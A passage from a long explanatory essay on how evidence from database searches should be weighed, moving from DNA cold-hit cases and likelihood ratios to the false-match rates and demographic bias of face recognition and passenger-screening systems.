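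Jenkins's lawyers argued that statisticians could not agree on how to weigh a cold hit. Courts in Washington, D.C., admitted new scientific evidence only if experts generally accepted the method behind it. The trial judge agreed with the defence and excluded the match. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals reversed that decision in *United States v. Jenkins* (2005). It reasoned that the experts disagreed about which question to ask, not about how to calculate the answers. The rarity of the profile, the chance that a search produces a match, and Balding and Donnelly's figure each correctly answer a different question. The court treated the choice between them as a matter of relevance, which judges decide. It found that the rarity figure is always relevant, and saw no sign that either it or N times p would unfairly prejudice the jury.

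In *People v. Nelson* (2008), the Supreme Court of California took the same view four months after Puckett's conviction. Dennis Nelson's DNA matched semen from the 1976 murder of Ollie George, a 19-year-old student, after a search of about 184,000 profiles. The laboratory compared 15 loci, and the jury heard odds of one in 930 sextillion (930 followed by 21 zeros). Nelson argued that this figure assumes a randomly chosen person, whereas he had been found through a database search. The court answered that the profile is just as rare however the police find someone who has it. Dividing by 184,000 would still have left odds of about one in 5 quintillion, which would have made little difference to the jury. In a footnote, the court added that N times p might also be admissible in a case with a larger database and shorter odds, both of which Puckett's case had.

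The court also pointed out that detectives had interviewed Nelson in 1976, after a witness recognised his car. If they had been able to test his DNA then, nobody would have questioned the rarity figure. This is a fair argument about Nelson, but it does not apply to cases like Puckett's, where the police had no earlier reason to suspect the defendant.

Kaye (2008), in *Rounding Up the Usual Suspects*, accepts the outcome of these rulings but criticises the reasoning. He thinks that by avoiding the debate among statisticians, the courts left their opinions without "any persuasive value". Everyone agrees on how to multiply 338,000 by one in 1.1 million, but whether the result measures the evidence against the defendant is partly a statistical question, and calling it relevance does not answer it. The better defence of the unadjusted figure is Balding and Donnelly's argument that a search does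 not weaken the match.

The judges in *Jenkins* also misdescribed the numbers they admitted. They took Balding and Donnelly's figure to be the probability that the matched person is the source, but it is a likelihood ratio. They also said that the rarity of a profile best expresses how likely the suspect is to be the source, which is close to the transposed conditional. This hardly matters when the odds are in the quintillions, but it can badly mislead a jury when they are 1 in 1.1 million and there is no other reason to suspect the person.

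Twenty-five statisticians had already written to California's Supreme Court to complain after a lower court ruled in 2006 that the search was irrelevant because only the defendant was on trial. Humes reports that they disagreed about how much a search matters but all agreed that courts must take it into account.

### Counting the people who have no alibi

Ayres and Nalebuff, in *The Rule of Probabilities* (2015), propose giving the jury what it needs to estimate the probability that the defendant is the source. Besides p, their method requires the number of people on file who could not be ruled out if they happened to match and the probability that the real source is on file.

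They use Puckett's case to show how to estimate the first. The landlady saw a white man, so a match with a woman, a Black man or anyone who was a child in 1972 would have been an obvious coincidence. By their estimates, 28.4% of the 338,711 people on file were white, 86% of those were men, and 42.7% of those were old enough. That leaves 35,325 people, among whom the expected number of coincidental matches is 0.032, compared with 0.31 for the whole database. The likelihood ratio for "the source is in the database" therefore rises from about 3 to about 31.

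About nine times in ten, a coincidental match would have been to someone who could not have been the killer. The actual match was to a white man of the right age who had lived in San Francisco, which is much less surprising if he was the killer.

The result still depends on the chance that the killer was on file. If it was 50%, the odds that Puckett was the killer are 31 to 1, a probability of 97%. If it was 10%, the odds are about 3.5 to 1, or 78%. If no one in the database were excluded, the same two assumptions would give 76% and 27%. Ayres and Nalebuff conclude that the evidence, properly presented, still pointed strongly to Puckett's guilt.

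The percentages should be treated with caution. They come from prison and census statistics because, as the paper acknowledges, the database itself was unavailable. If the landlady's description rules out women, it should also count against a man whose photographs from the 1970s show no beard or curly hair. Baker died in 1978, before any DNA database existed, so any probability jurors gave to his guilt would reduce the chance that the killer was in the database. But the judge had kept the evidence about Baker from them. The laboratory had used up the crime-scene DNA, and the bloodstained ticket had gone missing, so nobody could settle the question by testing.

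The absence of an alibi also means less as a case gets older. Almost 33 years had passed before Puckett had to account for that morning in 1972. By then, an innocent man would probably have been unable to prove where he had been, so Puckett's lack of an alibi is only weak evidence of guilt.

### What a second test can and cannot show

Some training material for American prosecutors offers a simpler way around the problem, which is to treat the database search as only an investigative lead. After a cold hit, the police take a new sample from the suspect and compare it with the crime-scene profile. Because this is a one-to-one comparison, the argument goes, the case is now like any other.

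Testing a new sample from the suspect will almost certainly expose a labelling mistake that attached his name to another man's profile. It can help rule out a coincidental match only if the laboratory tests additional loci. If the profile is his and matches the crime-scene profile by coincidence, a second test of the same loci is certain to match again, just as it would if he were guilty. The second result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives the jury no evidence about whether the match is a coincidence. Puckett's second test could only repeat the first, because the laboratory had no more loci to compare.

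Testing more loci can reveal that a DNA match is a coincidence. In 1999 the British police charged Raymond Easton, a 49-year-old man from Swindon, with a burglary in Bolton, about 200 miles away. His profile on the national database matched the crime-scene DNA at six loci, and the chance of a random person matching was 1 in 37 million. Easton had advanced Parkinson's disease and could barely walk without help. His solicitor pressed for more tests, and when the laboratory compared ten loci, he did not match. The database then held roughly 700,000 profiles, so if the culprit was not on file, a search had about a 1 in 50 chance of producing a false match. The police were running so many searches that a false match was bound to occur.

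Washington Monthly reports a similar case in Chicago in 2004, in which police matched DNA from a burglary to Diane Myers at six loci, although she had been in jail when the burglary happened.

In *Jenkins*, the suspect also matched at five loci that the search had not used. If the match at the first eight had been a coincidence, the new test would almost certainly have exposed it. The test was valuable because it added information, not because it compared only one person. The case was still a trawl rather than a confirmation case, because only the database search had made Jenkins a suspect.

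### When the other evidence points to innocence

In 1991 a man raped a woman, known in court as Miss M, who described him as white, clean-shaven and between 20 and 25. Two years later the police arrested Denis Adams over a different sexual offence, added his DNA profile to their database and found that it matched the semen from her case. According to Promega's *Bayes' Theorem*, Miss M could not pick him out of a line-up, and his girlfriend said he had been with her that night. Nautilus' *The Odds of Innocence*, which tells the story under another name, adds that he was 37 and that Miss M said he was not her attacker. The prosecution put the random match probability at 1 in 200 million.

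Apart from the DNA, all the evidence was in Adams's favour. Peter Donnelly, who had worked with Balding on database searches, testified for the defence and explained Bayes' rule to the jury. In his illustration, the prior odds that Adams was the source were about 1 in 200,000, based on the number of men in the area. He suggested that Miss M's failure to identify Adams was nine times as likely if he was innocent, and the alibi twice as likely, which lowers the odds to 1 in 3.6 million. Multiplying by the laboratory's figure of 200 million for the DNA raises them to about 55 to 1, or 98%. The defence disputed that figure, and using 2 million instead gives 36%. The DNA could therefore outweigh the other evidence only if the laboratory's figure was close to right.

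The jury convicted him. In 1996 the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial because the judge had not told jurors how to weigh the evidence if they preferred not to use Bayes' rule. A second jury also convicted him, and in 1997 the Court of Appeal upheld the verdict and said that Bayesian calculations had no place in ordinary criminal trials because they interfered with the jury's task. Jurors are therefore left to use common sense to combine a number in the hundreds of millions with an alibi. It is hard to see how they could do this well, though Donnelly's factors of nine and two were only guesses.

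### Errors outside the arithmetic

A random match probability covers only one way for an innocent person to match. A laboratory can also report a match between samples that do not match. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken, in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence* (2003), include both risks in the likelihood ratio. If p is the random match probability and e is the chance that the laboratory wrongly reports a match, then:

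likelihood ratio = 1 / (p + e × (1 − p))

When p is far smaller than e, the ratio is close to 1/e, and making the profile rarer barely increases it. The table gives their results for a profile that one person in a billion has. Prior odds of 2 to 1 represent a confirmation case with fairly good evidence, and odds of 1 to 1,000 represent a cold hit with very little.

| Chance of a false report | Odds that the suspect is the source, prior 2:1 | Odds that the suspect is the source, prior 1:1,000 |
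|---|---|---|
| None | 2 billion to 1 | 1 million to 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 200 to 1 | 1 to 10 |

At the time, most estimates of the error rate fell between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, though repeating the test could lower it. An Oklahoma jury convicted Timothy Durham of raping a child, although 11 witnesses put him in another state. It did so partly because a laboratory had misread a mixture of the victim's DNA and the rapist's as a single profile that matched Durham's. Repeating the test can reproduce a mistake like that. *The danger of DNA* (Dolan and Felch, 2008) reports that New Jersey prosecutors charged Jerry Bellamy with a 1968 murder. Two years later, investigators discovered that DNA from his sample, which the same laboratory was testing for an unrelated case, had contaminated the evidence.

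Thompson, Taroni and Aitken agree with Donnelly and Friedman that mix-ups should be rarer in trawls, but point out that a laboratory can still misread a result. Bellamy's case also shows that samples from unrelated cases can contaminate each other. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken do not claim to know e for any particular case, which weakens their table as a way to judge a real defendant. Not knowing e weakens the prosecution's case equally, because a jury that hears only p may take it for the chance of any error.

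DNA can also reach a crime scene when the person it came from was never there. In 2012 Californian police charged Lukis Anderson with murder after his DNA was found on the victim's fingernails. He had been in hospital that night, and the paramedics who took him there had later attended to the victim. The laboratory had made no mistake, and testing more loci would still have produced a match.

### Can a match alone convict?

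English courts allow convictions based on DNA alone in some circumstances. In *R v FNC* (2015), the Court of Appeal held that a very strong match is enough for a case to go to the jury if the offender clearly left the DNA while committing the crime. In *R v Tsekiri* (2017), a robbery case, the DNA was on the door handle of the victim's car. The court said that no rule prevents a jury from convicting on DNA alone when it comes from an object at the scene, but judges should consider the circumstances, including whether there is another explanation for the DNA, whether the object was connected with the crime and easy to move, whether anything links the defendant to the area, and whether the DNA could have got there indirectly. Tsekiri had offered no explanation, and his conviction stood.

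Scotland's approach differs less from this in practice than its corroboration rule suggests. The rule requires evidence from at least two independent sources for each essential fact, including the culprit's identity. But Scottish courts have long accepted a fingerprint found in incriminating circumstances as sufficient proof of identity if two experts vouch for it, and they have treated DNA in a similar way. A second expert guards against a misread result but not against coincidence or contamination, so this kind of corroboration would not necessarily have protected Easton or Bellamy.

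Andrea Roth, who represented Jenkins in his 2005 appeal, argues in *Safety in Numbers?* (2010) that a DNA match alone can sometimes meet the criminal standard. Proof beyond reasonable doubt requires jurors to actually believe the defendant is guilty. She thinks a high enough probability that the defendant is the source of the DNA can justify that belief, provided that jurors understand the probability as a chance of error. The practical case for her view is strong, because there may never be other evidence in an old rape by a stranger, and courts already allow convictions on the word of a single eyewitness, which is much more likely to be wrong than a full-profile DNA match.

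The case against convicting on a DNA match alone is that the prior odds are low when a suspect is found by searching a database. Suppose that conviction requires odds of 99 to 1, a standard that Thompson, Taroni and Aitken take from the nineteenth-century legal writer Thomas Starkie. If the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, the laboratory's chance of a false match would have to be below about 1 in 99,000, however rare the profile. Few laboratories could prove that their error rate is that low.

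Philosophers have a more basic objection to convicting on statistics alone, which would apply even if the probabilities were known exactly. L. Jonathan Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977) describes a hypothetical rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom paid. The organisers sue one spectator at random. There is a 50.1% chance that he is a gatecrasher, and civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than false. But almost everyone thinks the organisers should lose. If statistics alone are not enough there, perhaps a 99.9% chance based only on statistics should not be enough to send someone to prison.

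One explanation, from Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), is that the evidence against the spectator would have been the same if he had paid. A DNA match is different, because the defendant would almost certainly not have matched if he had not left the sample. The philosopher Martin Smith suggests that good evidence would call for a special explanation if it turned out to be misleading. When an eyewitness is wrong, we expect to find a reason, such as bad light or a lie, but a coincidental match needs no such reason, since someone had to have the same profile. On this view, a cold hit alone should never be enough to convict, even at odds of a trillion to one.

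That conclusion is hard to accept for a complete profile, which probably matches nobody else on earth, but it is more persuasive for a partial one. By the prosecutor's own count, the DNA evidence against Puckett applied equally to seven or eight other men in California, and only the other evidence could distinguish him from them.

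## Does the reasoning about DNA carry over to AI flags?

A search for a full DNA profile almost never matches an innocent person by coincidence, but a system that scores a whole population usually flags many innocent people. Pollanen argues that this difference settles the dispute over cold hits. On this account, Balding was right about DNA, where the expected number of false matches (N times q) is far below 1, and Stockmarr's caution applies to mass surveillance, where it is far above 1.

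### Two regimes of N times q

If a laboratory searches a million profiles, one of which belongs to the culprit, and the random match probability is one in a trillion, then N times q is one in a million, and a single match is almost certainly correct. The system from the first section, which accepts any 15 matches among 1,000 indicators, flags about 226 innocent people in a million. If one person in the million is guilty and the system is sure to flag them, each flag has a likelihood ratio of about 4,400, but each person flagged has only one chance in 227 of being guilty.

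The contrast is real, but precision depends on how N times q compares with the number of guilty people the system is expected to flag, as Pollanen also shows, and not on whether N times q is above or below 1. A fraud screen with 10 false flags and 1,000 correct ones has excellent precision, although its N times q is 10. A DNA search with an N times q of 0.01 has poor precision if the culprit has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being on file, because coincidental matches will then outnumber correct ones ten to one.

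Pollanen's formula also uses a single number for the size of the database and the pool of possible culprits. In John Puckett's case, it turns prior odds of 1 to 338,000 into odds of 3.25 to 1, or 76%. The earlier calculation, which allowed for 2 million possible sources, gave 40%. The 76% assumes that the culprit is certainly in the database, but the formula leaves out the fact that nobody else matched. Under that assumption, a lone match would have to be the culprit, because the search ruled out everyone else. These simplifications make no practical difference with a one-in-a-trillion profile, but disputes tend to be about partial profiles.

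The two regimes do not really resolve the statisticians' dispute either, because both sides already agreed on the posterior odds for any value of N times q. The likelihood ratio, s divided by q, does not depend on N, so match evidence does not lose weight as the searched population grows, contrary to what Pollanen writes. Growth lowers only the prior odds, and only if the number of guilty people stays fixed. A welfare agency that takes over a second region of the same size and with the same rate of fraud gets twice as many false flags and twice as many correct ones.

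Pollanen's strongest claim is that beyond a critical scale, no change of threshold can prevent failure. But in the model itself, raising the threshold from 15 indicators to 20 cuts the expected false flags from 226 to about 0.35. The system would then miss any guilty person who matches fewer than 20, so whether a higher threshold can prevent failure depends on how many indicators guilty people match, which the calculation of false flags doesn't include.

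The paper is more convincing about what happens when an agency keeps its threshold and collects more data. In one example, a border system checks travellers against 100 indicators, each of which an innocent person has a 1% chance of matching, and flags anyone who matches at least five. If the number of indicators grows by 50% a year, Pollanen estimates that the system would fail after about four years. By then the average innocent traveller would match five indicators, and the system would flag more than half of innocent travellers. But the system would fail the N-times-q standard from its first day, when it would flag 0.37% of innocent travellers, or about 3,700 in every million.

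Pollanen did not check these figures against a working surveillance system, where people's habits would make the indicators overlap. He roughly estimates that a year of daily location records contains only about six independent observations if a person's routine persists for a month. Someone whose weekly route passes a suspicious address will match repeatedly for the same innocent reason.

### How a face search works

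A face search is the AI flag most like a DNA trawl, because the image shows a real person. The search starts with a *probe image*, such as a still from a shop's camera. A neural network converts the face into a *template*, a list of numbers that should be similar for any photograph of that person. The software compares this template with those of the faces in the *gallery*, which might hold everyone the police have arrested, and gives each comparison a *similarity score*. It then sorts the scores and returns a *candidate list* of the most similar faces.

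An operator can set the software to return a fixed number of faces, however low their scores. The operator can instead set a *threshold*, so that the software returns only faces scoring above it and sometimes returns nobody. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition software, reports that police searches have historically used a fixed number and no threshold. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that such a search returns a full list even if the person in the probe image is not in the gallery, in which case every face on the list is wrong.

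Suppose detectives run 100 searches like this, and the culprit is in the gallery in half of them. When he is there, the software ranks him first 80% of the time, so the top candidate is the culprit in 40 searches. In another 10, he is further down the list or missing from it, and in the remaining 50 he is not in the gallery. So 60 of the 100 top candidates are the wrong person. Even a perfect algorithm would get only 50 right, because it cannot identify a culprit whose photograph is not in the gallery.

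The similarity score shown beside each face does not change how many of the 100 leads are correct. Developers choose their own scales, such as 0 to 1, 0 to 100 or 300 to 10,000, and NIST warns that a similarity score cannot be interpreted as the probability of a match. Even if the screen showed "97%" beside every top candidate, only 40% of them would be correct. High scores could help identify the better leads, but only if someone had measured how often candidates with such scores are correct.

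The true figure is below 40% if the detectives have overestimated how often the culprit is in their gallery, and they can seldom check. If only one culprit in five is on file, the top candidate is right 16% of the time. Mistaking such a lead for an identification can deprive someone of months of freedom, as it did a Tennessee grandmother whose case appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

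### Larger galleries and worse photographs

A threshold lets the software return nobody, but some innocent people will still score above it. Let f be the *false match rate*, the chance that photographs of two different people score above the threshold. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the chance that a search for someone who is not in a gallery of N people returns at least one false candidate:

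1 − (1 − f)^N, which is close to N × f when f is small

The calculation is the same as for coincidental DNA matches. If f is one in a million, a search of 100,000 faces returns at least one false candidate about 10% of the time, and a search of a million faces 63% of the time. With 12 million faces, a false candidate is practically certain. The operator can raise the threshold to reduce false candidates, but the search will then miss more of the people who are in the gallery.

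Most search algorithms follow this formula, according to NIST, but a significant minority do not. Some adjust their scores so that the false positive rate stays constant as the gallery grows. This is an advantage over a DNA search, where each added profile brings a fixed chance of a coincidental match. However, the score then often depends on who else is in the gallery as well as on the two photographs, so the same pair could score differently in another police force's database.

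The false match rate also varies greatly between groups. When NIST compared good-quality portraits using one algorithm at a single threshold, two different Polish men aged 20 to 35 matched about once in 16,000 comparisons, and two different Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72. In a search, the chance of a false candidate also depends on who is in the gallery. NIST gives the example of a gallery with 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and an algorithm that confuses two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million. A search for a woman who is not in this gallery returns a false candidate 18% of the time, and a search for an absent man less than 1% of the time, even though the gallery has fewer women.

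Differences between real algorithms can be just as large. For one algorithm in NIST's tables, searches for absent East Asian women returned false candidates about 200 times as often as searches for absent Eastern European women, partly because the gallery held more than three times as many East Asian women. For another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times the rate for Eastern European women, so a careful buyer can avoid much of the problem. NIST attributes the variation to developers who do not train on diverse faces or do not train their algorithms to equalise false positives.

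The best face recognition algorithms are now extremely accurate on photographs taken in good conditions. Patrick Grother, who works on NIST's tests, put a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people. The leading algorithms of 2026 ranked it first even when the probe image showed his head turned 90 degrees. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) lists the conditions under which a search will always succeed. The algorithm must be recent and among the best, the gallery photograph must not be too old, and the image must be unmanipulated and have limited quality problems. The person must also be in the database, which detectives usually cannot check.

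Outside those conditions, poor photographs can cause false matches as well as missed ones. Grother shows a face only 32 by 24 pixels that gets a high score against a photograph of somebody else. False matches also become more common as the head turns away from the camera. NIST found in 2019 that even when an algorithm put the right person first, the scores for at least 5% of images were too weak to separate true matches from false ones. Algorithms have improved since, but NIST still says nobody has fully characterised the combined effect of poor photographs and demographic differences. For some algorithms, poor quality may narrow the gap between groups.

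### What the British test measured

British police search about 19 million custody photographs around 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives error rates for the software they used, an algorithm from Cognitec. The laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, photographed 401 volunteers, most of them actors and extras and some of them teenage police cadets. It searched for them in a gallery of about 180,000 custody images, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people.

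For 3,914 of the searches, the laboratory left the volunteer's own photograph out of the gallery, so any candidate the software returned was a false match. At a threshold of 0.8, the software returned at least one candidate in 5.5% of these searches for Black volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 0.04% for white volunteers. The table also shows how often the software found volunteers who were in the gallery.

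| Threshold | Found, if in the gallery | False candidate, if absent: all | Black | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 23.7% | 18.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 51.0% | 43.7% | 11.6% |

The 5.5% is the share of searches that return a false match when the probe image shows a Black person who is absent from the gallery. It is not the share of Black people the software misidentifies, or the share of its matches for Black people that are wrong. A false match harms the person in the gallery whose face comes up, not the person in the probe image. The laboratory found that the two usually, though not always, belong to the same ethnic group. Each search involves some 180,000 comparisons, so any one photograph in the gallery has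 a tiny chance of coming up.

The averages also combine different rates for men and women. At the same threshold, the rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Among Asian volunteers, it was higher for men (5.3%) than for women (3.0%), though that gap could be chance. The standard error of the white rate is as large as the rate, so we can't say exactly how many times higher the other groups' rates are. But the gap between white volunteers and the other two groups is far too large to be chance.

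A threshold makes the results much better than in the example with 100 searches and no threshold. If half the people searched for are in the gallery and the software performs as it did in the test at 0.8, then of the searches that return anyone, about 97% return the right person. However, the test used good photographs and a gallery about a hundredth the size of the national one. By NIST's formula, the false positive rate would rise from 2.7% with 180,000 images to about 94% with 19 million.

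The real rate is probably lower. Most people arrested in England and Wales are white men, for whom the software rarely returned a false candidate. When the laboratory reweighted its searches to match arrest figures, the share that returned a false candidate at a threshold of 0.7 fell from 34% to 13%. Cognitec's algorithm may also be one of those whose false positives do not grow in proportion to the gallery. The laboratory tested only one gallery size, so its figures don't show whether this is true.

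The police changed the threshold while the system was in use. The journalists Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. They reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned potential matches from 56% to 14%. The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council refused to say which threshold was in use at the end of 2025.

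How much the police lost by raising the threshold depends on how many of the missing leads were correct. In the laboratory's test, going from 0.8 to 0.9 would have lost only about 7% of the true matches. If police photographs were as good as the volunteers', most of the leads that disappeared must have been false, but if they are much worse, the higher threshold may have removed many correct leads too. The figures that Wilding and Boffey obtained don't separate correct leads from false ones, though the police could estimate how many were correct by tracing what happened to a sample of the leads.

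The Home Office says that the police treat search results as intelligence, not evidence, and must seek corroboration before they act. It has also bought a replacement algorithm that it says the police can use at settings with no significant demographic variation.

### Where the comparison with DNA breaks down

A laboratory can calculate how rare a DNA profile is because it knows how common each genetic marker is in the population. When a sample has degraded, as in Puckett's case, it makes the same calculation with fewer markers. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate from first principles how many people share a face. A similarity score is only the output of a face recognition network, and it can rise for the wrong person when the image is very small or blurred.

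DNA laboratories can also test more loci, which is how Raymond Easton's lawyer exposed a coincidental match. A face search has no equivalent test, because a second photograph of the innocent candidate will still resemble the culprit. A different algorithm may make the same mistake, and so may a human reviewer or an eyewitness who sees the lookalike in a line-up.

Evidence that would help to confirm a DNA match is also weaker after a face search. Puckett was white and old enough to be the killer, which was some evidence against him because most coincidental DNA matches would have been to people who could not have been the killer. A false candidate in a face search will usually be of the right sex and about the right age and ethnic group, because the algorithm picks people who look like the person in the picture. A detective therefore learns very little from finding that the candidate fits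 the witness's description.

Error rates for AI systems also go out of date in a way that the rarity of a DNA profile does not. When the National Physical Laboratory tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, the current version was 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The company said that its upgrades had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. That may well be true, but a court or an agency then needs to know which version produced a flag. NIST notes that the meaning of a threshold often changes between versions, so an agency that upgrades its software and keeps its threshold at 0.8 may be using a stricter or looser test than before.

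The comparison with DNA is weakest for flags about conduct. In a DNA case somebody left the sample, and in a face search somebody is in the picture, so clearing one person makes everyone else slightly more likely to be the person sought. A welfare agency screening for fraud has no sample or picture that must belong to one of its claimants. There may be no fraudsters among them or thousands, and clearing one claimant doesn't make the others more likely to be guilty.

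It is also harder to measure how often such a system is right. A tester can establish beyond doubt that two photographs show different people, but whether a claim was fraudulent often depends on what officials decided about the claimant's intentions. If those officials investigated only the people whom an earlier system flagged, nobody knows how many guilty people it missed. A flag for a threat is even harder to check because it concerns something that has not happened. If the police visit the person and no attack follows, either the visit prevented one or none was going to happen. Such a flag has a likelihood ratio in principle, but it is hard to see how anyone could estimate it well.

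### Turning a face score into a likelihood ratio

For faces, at least, forensic scientists in several countries, including the Netherlands and Switzerland, have worked on the missing likelihood ratio by developing *score-based likelihood ratios*. They collect pairs of photographs taken in conditions like those of the case, for example blurred camera stills and custody photographs. Some pairs show the same person and others show two different people. The researchers run the algorithm on both groups and record how often each score occurs. The likelihood ratio for a score of, say, 0.82 is its frequency among same-person pairs divided by its frequency among different-person pairs.

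The ratios then need checking on new pairs. If the method is well *calibrated*, a ratio of 100 turns up 100 times as often for pairs that show the same person as for pairs that do not. A common summary measure, the log-likelihood-ratio cost, penalises a method most heavily when it gives a large ratio in the wrong direction. A perfect method scores 0, and a method that always reports a ratio of 1, which gives no information, scores 1. A poorly calibrated method can score above 1, in which case a court would be better off without it.

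The National Physical Laboratory's rates allow a rough version of this calculation for whole searches, because they show how often the best score fell in each range when the person was in the gallery and when they were absent.

| Best score in the search | Person in the gallery | Person absent | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 5.5% | 0.2% | about 28 |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 1.6% | 2.5% | about 0.6 |
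| 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.5% | 10.4% | about 0.05 |

Taken together, all scores above 0.8 have a likelihood ratio of about 37 (99.0% divided by 2.7%). But a best score of 0.82 has a ratio below 1, so it is slightly more likely when the person is not on file than when they are. If the culprit had an even chance of being on file, a top candidate scoring 0.82 would be the right person about 39% of the time, and one scoring 0.87 about 96% of the time. An officer who knows only that the candidate "passed the threshold" cannot tell these cases apart.

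The same score also has a different value as evidence for different people. In the 0.80 to 0.85 range, the ratio is about 0.16 for searches with a Black woman's photograph and about 45 for those with a white person's, although the second figure may rest on a single false positive. Researchers therefore have to choose which pairs of different people to use. Pairs of random strangers would make most matches look too strong, because strangers often differ in sex, age or ethnic group, which the picture usually already shows.

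The amount of data limits how large a ratio anyone can justify. None of the 3,914 searches for absent volunteers returned a candidate above 0.9, but the searches came from only 401 people, many of whom appeared in several photographs. If each person counts as a single trial, the results support a ratio of only about 120 for such scores, whereas counting every search separately would suggest more than 1,000. The lower figure applies only to good photographs, this version of the software and a gallery of this size and composition.

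The old dispute about cold hits applies here too, because the ratios in the table concern whether the culprit is anywhere in the gallery. Like Stockmarr's ratio, they are multiplied by the prior odds that the culprit is there. A ratio for one pair of photographs is multiplied by the prior odds that this particular person is in the picture. Suppose a well-calibrated method gives a pair a ratio of 1,000. If the picture could show anyone in a city of a million, the candidate has about one chance in 1,000 of being the person in it. If it could show only one of ten people known to have been in the shop, and nothing else distinguishes them, the same ratio gives the candidate a 99% chance.

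## How often have flagged people turned out to be innocent?

The National Physical Laboratory could check every match in its test because it had photographed the volunteers itself. Agencies that act on flags rarely have records that would let them do this, but officials, auditors and journalists have traced what happened to the people flagged by several systems in use. The share who turned out to be innocent ranges from about 1% or less for police cameras in London to 85% for an unemployment-fraud system in Michigan. Depending on the system, "innocent" can mean that someone is not the person on a police watchlist, is a citizen, or is entitled to a benefit.

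### Police cameras in London

In live face recognition, cameras scan people as they walk past. Software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for and alerts nearby officers when a face scores above a threshold. The Metropolitan Police's deployments led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The force scanned more than three million faces in that time and had 10 false alerts, the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports. Officers did not stop four of the 10 people and spoke briefly to the other six, according to the Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*.

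If each arrest began with an alert, at least 962 alerts were correct and at most about 1% were false. This count is more trustworthy than most because an officer can usually confirm someone's identity on the spot.

The Metropolitan Police prefer to cite a false alert rate of 0.0003%, or about one in 300,000, which is the number of false alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by Big Brother Watch, a group that campaigns against the technology, reports that the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at some of London's busiest stations and had one false alert and no correct ones. The rate per face was almost the same, yet the only alert was wrong. The rate per face is a false positive rate, but an officer who has just received an alert needs to know the precision, which is the share of alerts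 that are correct.

Facial recognition has improved a great deal since 2020. The Verge's *London's Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 people's faces without their consent last week* reports that one week of scanning that year produced eight matches, of which one was correct. That is about 250 times as many false alerts per face as in 2025. Sussex Police have called their system "100 percent" accurate after it scanned 180,000 faces and produced 61 alerts without a mistake, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. At London's 2025 rate, 180,000 faces should produce 0.6 false alerts, so a clean record is unsurprising and does not show that the software never errs.

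Eight of the 10 false alerts in London involved black people. The Metropolitan Police said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on who walked past and who was on the watchlist. If half of the people at risk of a false alert were black, the chance that eight or more of the 10 would be black is about 1 in 20. If 30% were, the chance is about 1 in 600.

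Face recognition software can also match a person correctly every time and still lead to an injustice, if the police put the wrong person on the watchlist. In April 2026 a 59-year-old roofer cleared his name in court after police had arrested him at a live face recognition deployment and held him for 24 hours. Big Brother Watch's *Man hauled to court after facial recognition mistook him for someone else* (2026) does not say whether the software or the watchlist was at fault, but the group called on the police to disclose how many innocent people they had put on watchlists.

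The Metropolitan Police defend the system by saying that it catches dangerous offenders, that signs tell the public about deployments and that trained officers decide what to do about each alert. The force also says in *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* that about 80% of Londoners support it.

### Air passengers and the EU Court of Justice

Airlines flying into or out of the European Union must send booking details, called passenger name records (PNR), to a police unit in each country. The unit's software compares them with databases of wanted people and objects, and with "pre-determined criteria", patterns that officials associate with terrorism or serious crime. Staff must check every match by hand before anyone acts on it. A European Commission review (2020) found that every member state had written this requirement into law.

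In 2019 the software flagged 0.59% of passengers, and the units referred 0.11% of all passengers to the police or other authorities. For every million passengers, that is 5,900 flags, of which reviewers discarded about 4,800. The Commission nonetheless took the small percentages as a sign that the screening was well targeted. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case that a Belgian human rights group brought against Belgium's passenger-data law, the Court of Justice of the European Union noted that at least five out of six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 turned out on review to be false matches.

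Most of those people probably never knew they had been flagged, since reviewers dropped their cases after a desk review. The remaining one in six were not necessarily guilty either. A reviewer thought their cases worth passing on, but the figure doesn't show how many of them the police later arrested or courts convicted.

The Court upheld the scheme but read its rules narrowly, and it treated the false matches as a reason to require meaningful human review. Member states must give reviewers clear and objective criteria for deciding whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The units must keep records of their reviews, and if a reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's conclusion. A court hearing a passenger's challenge must be able to examine the criteria and how the software applied them.

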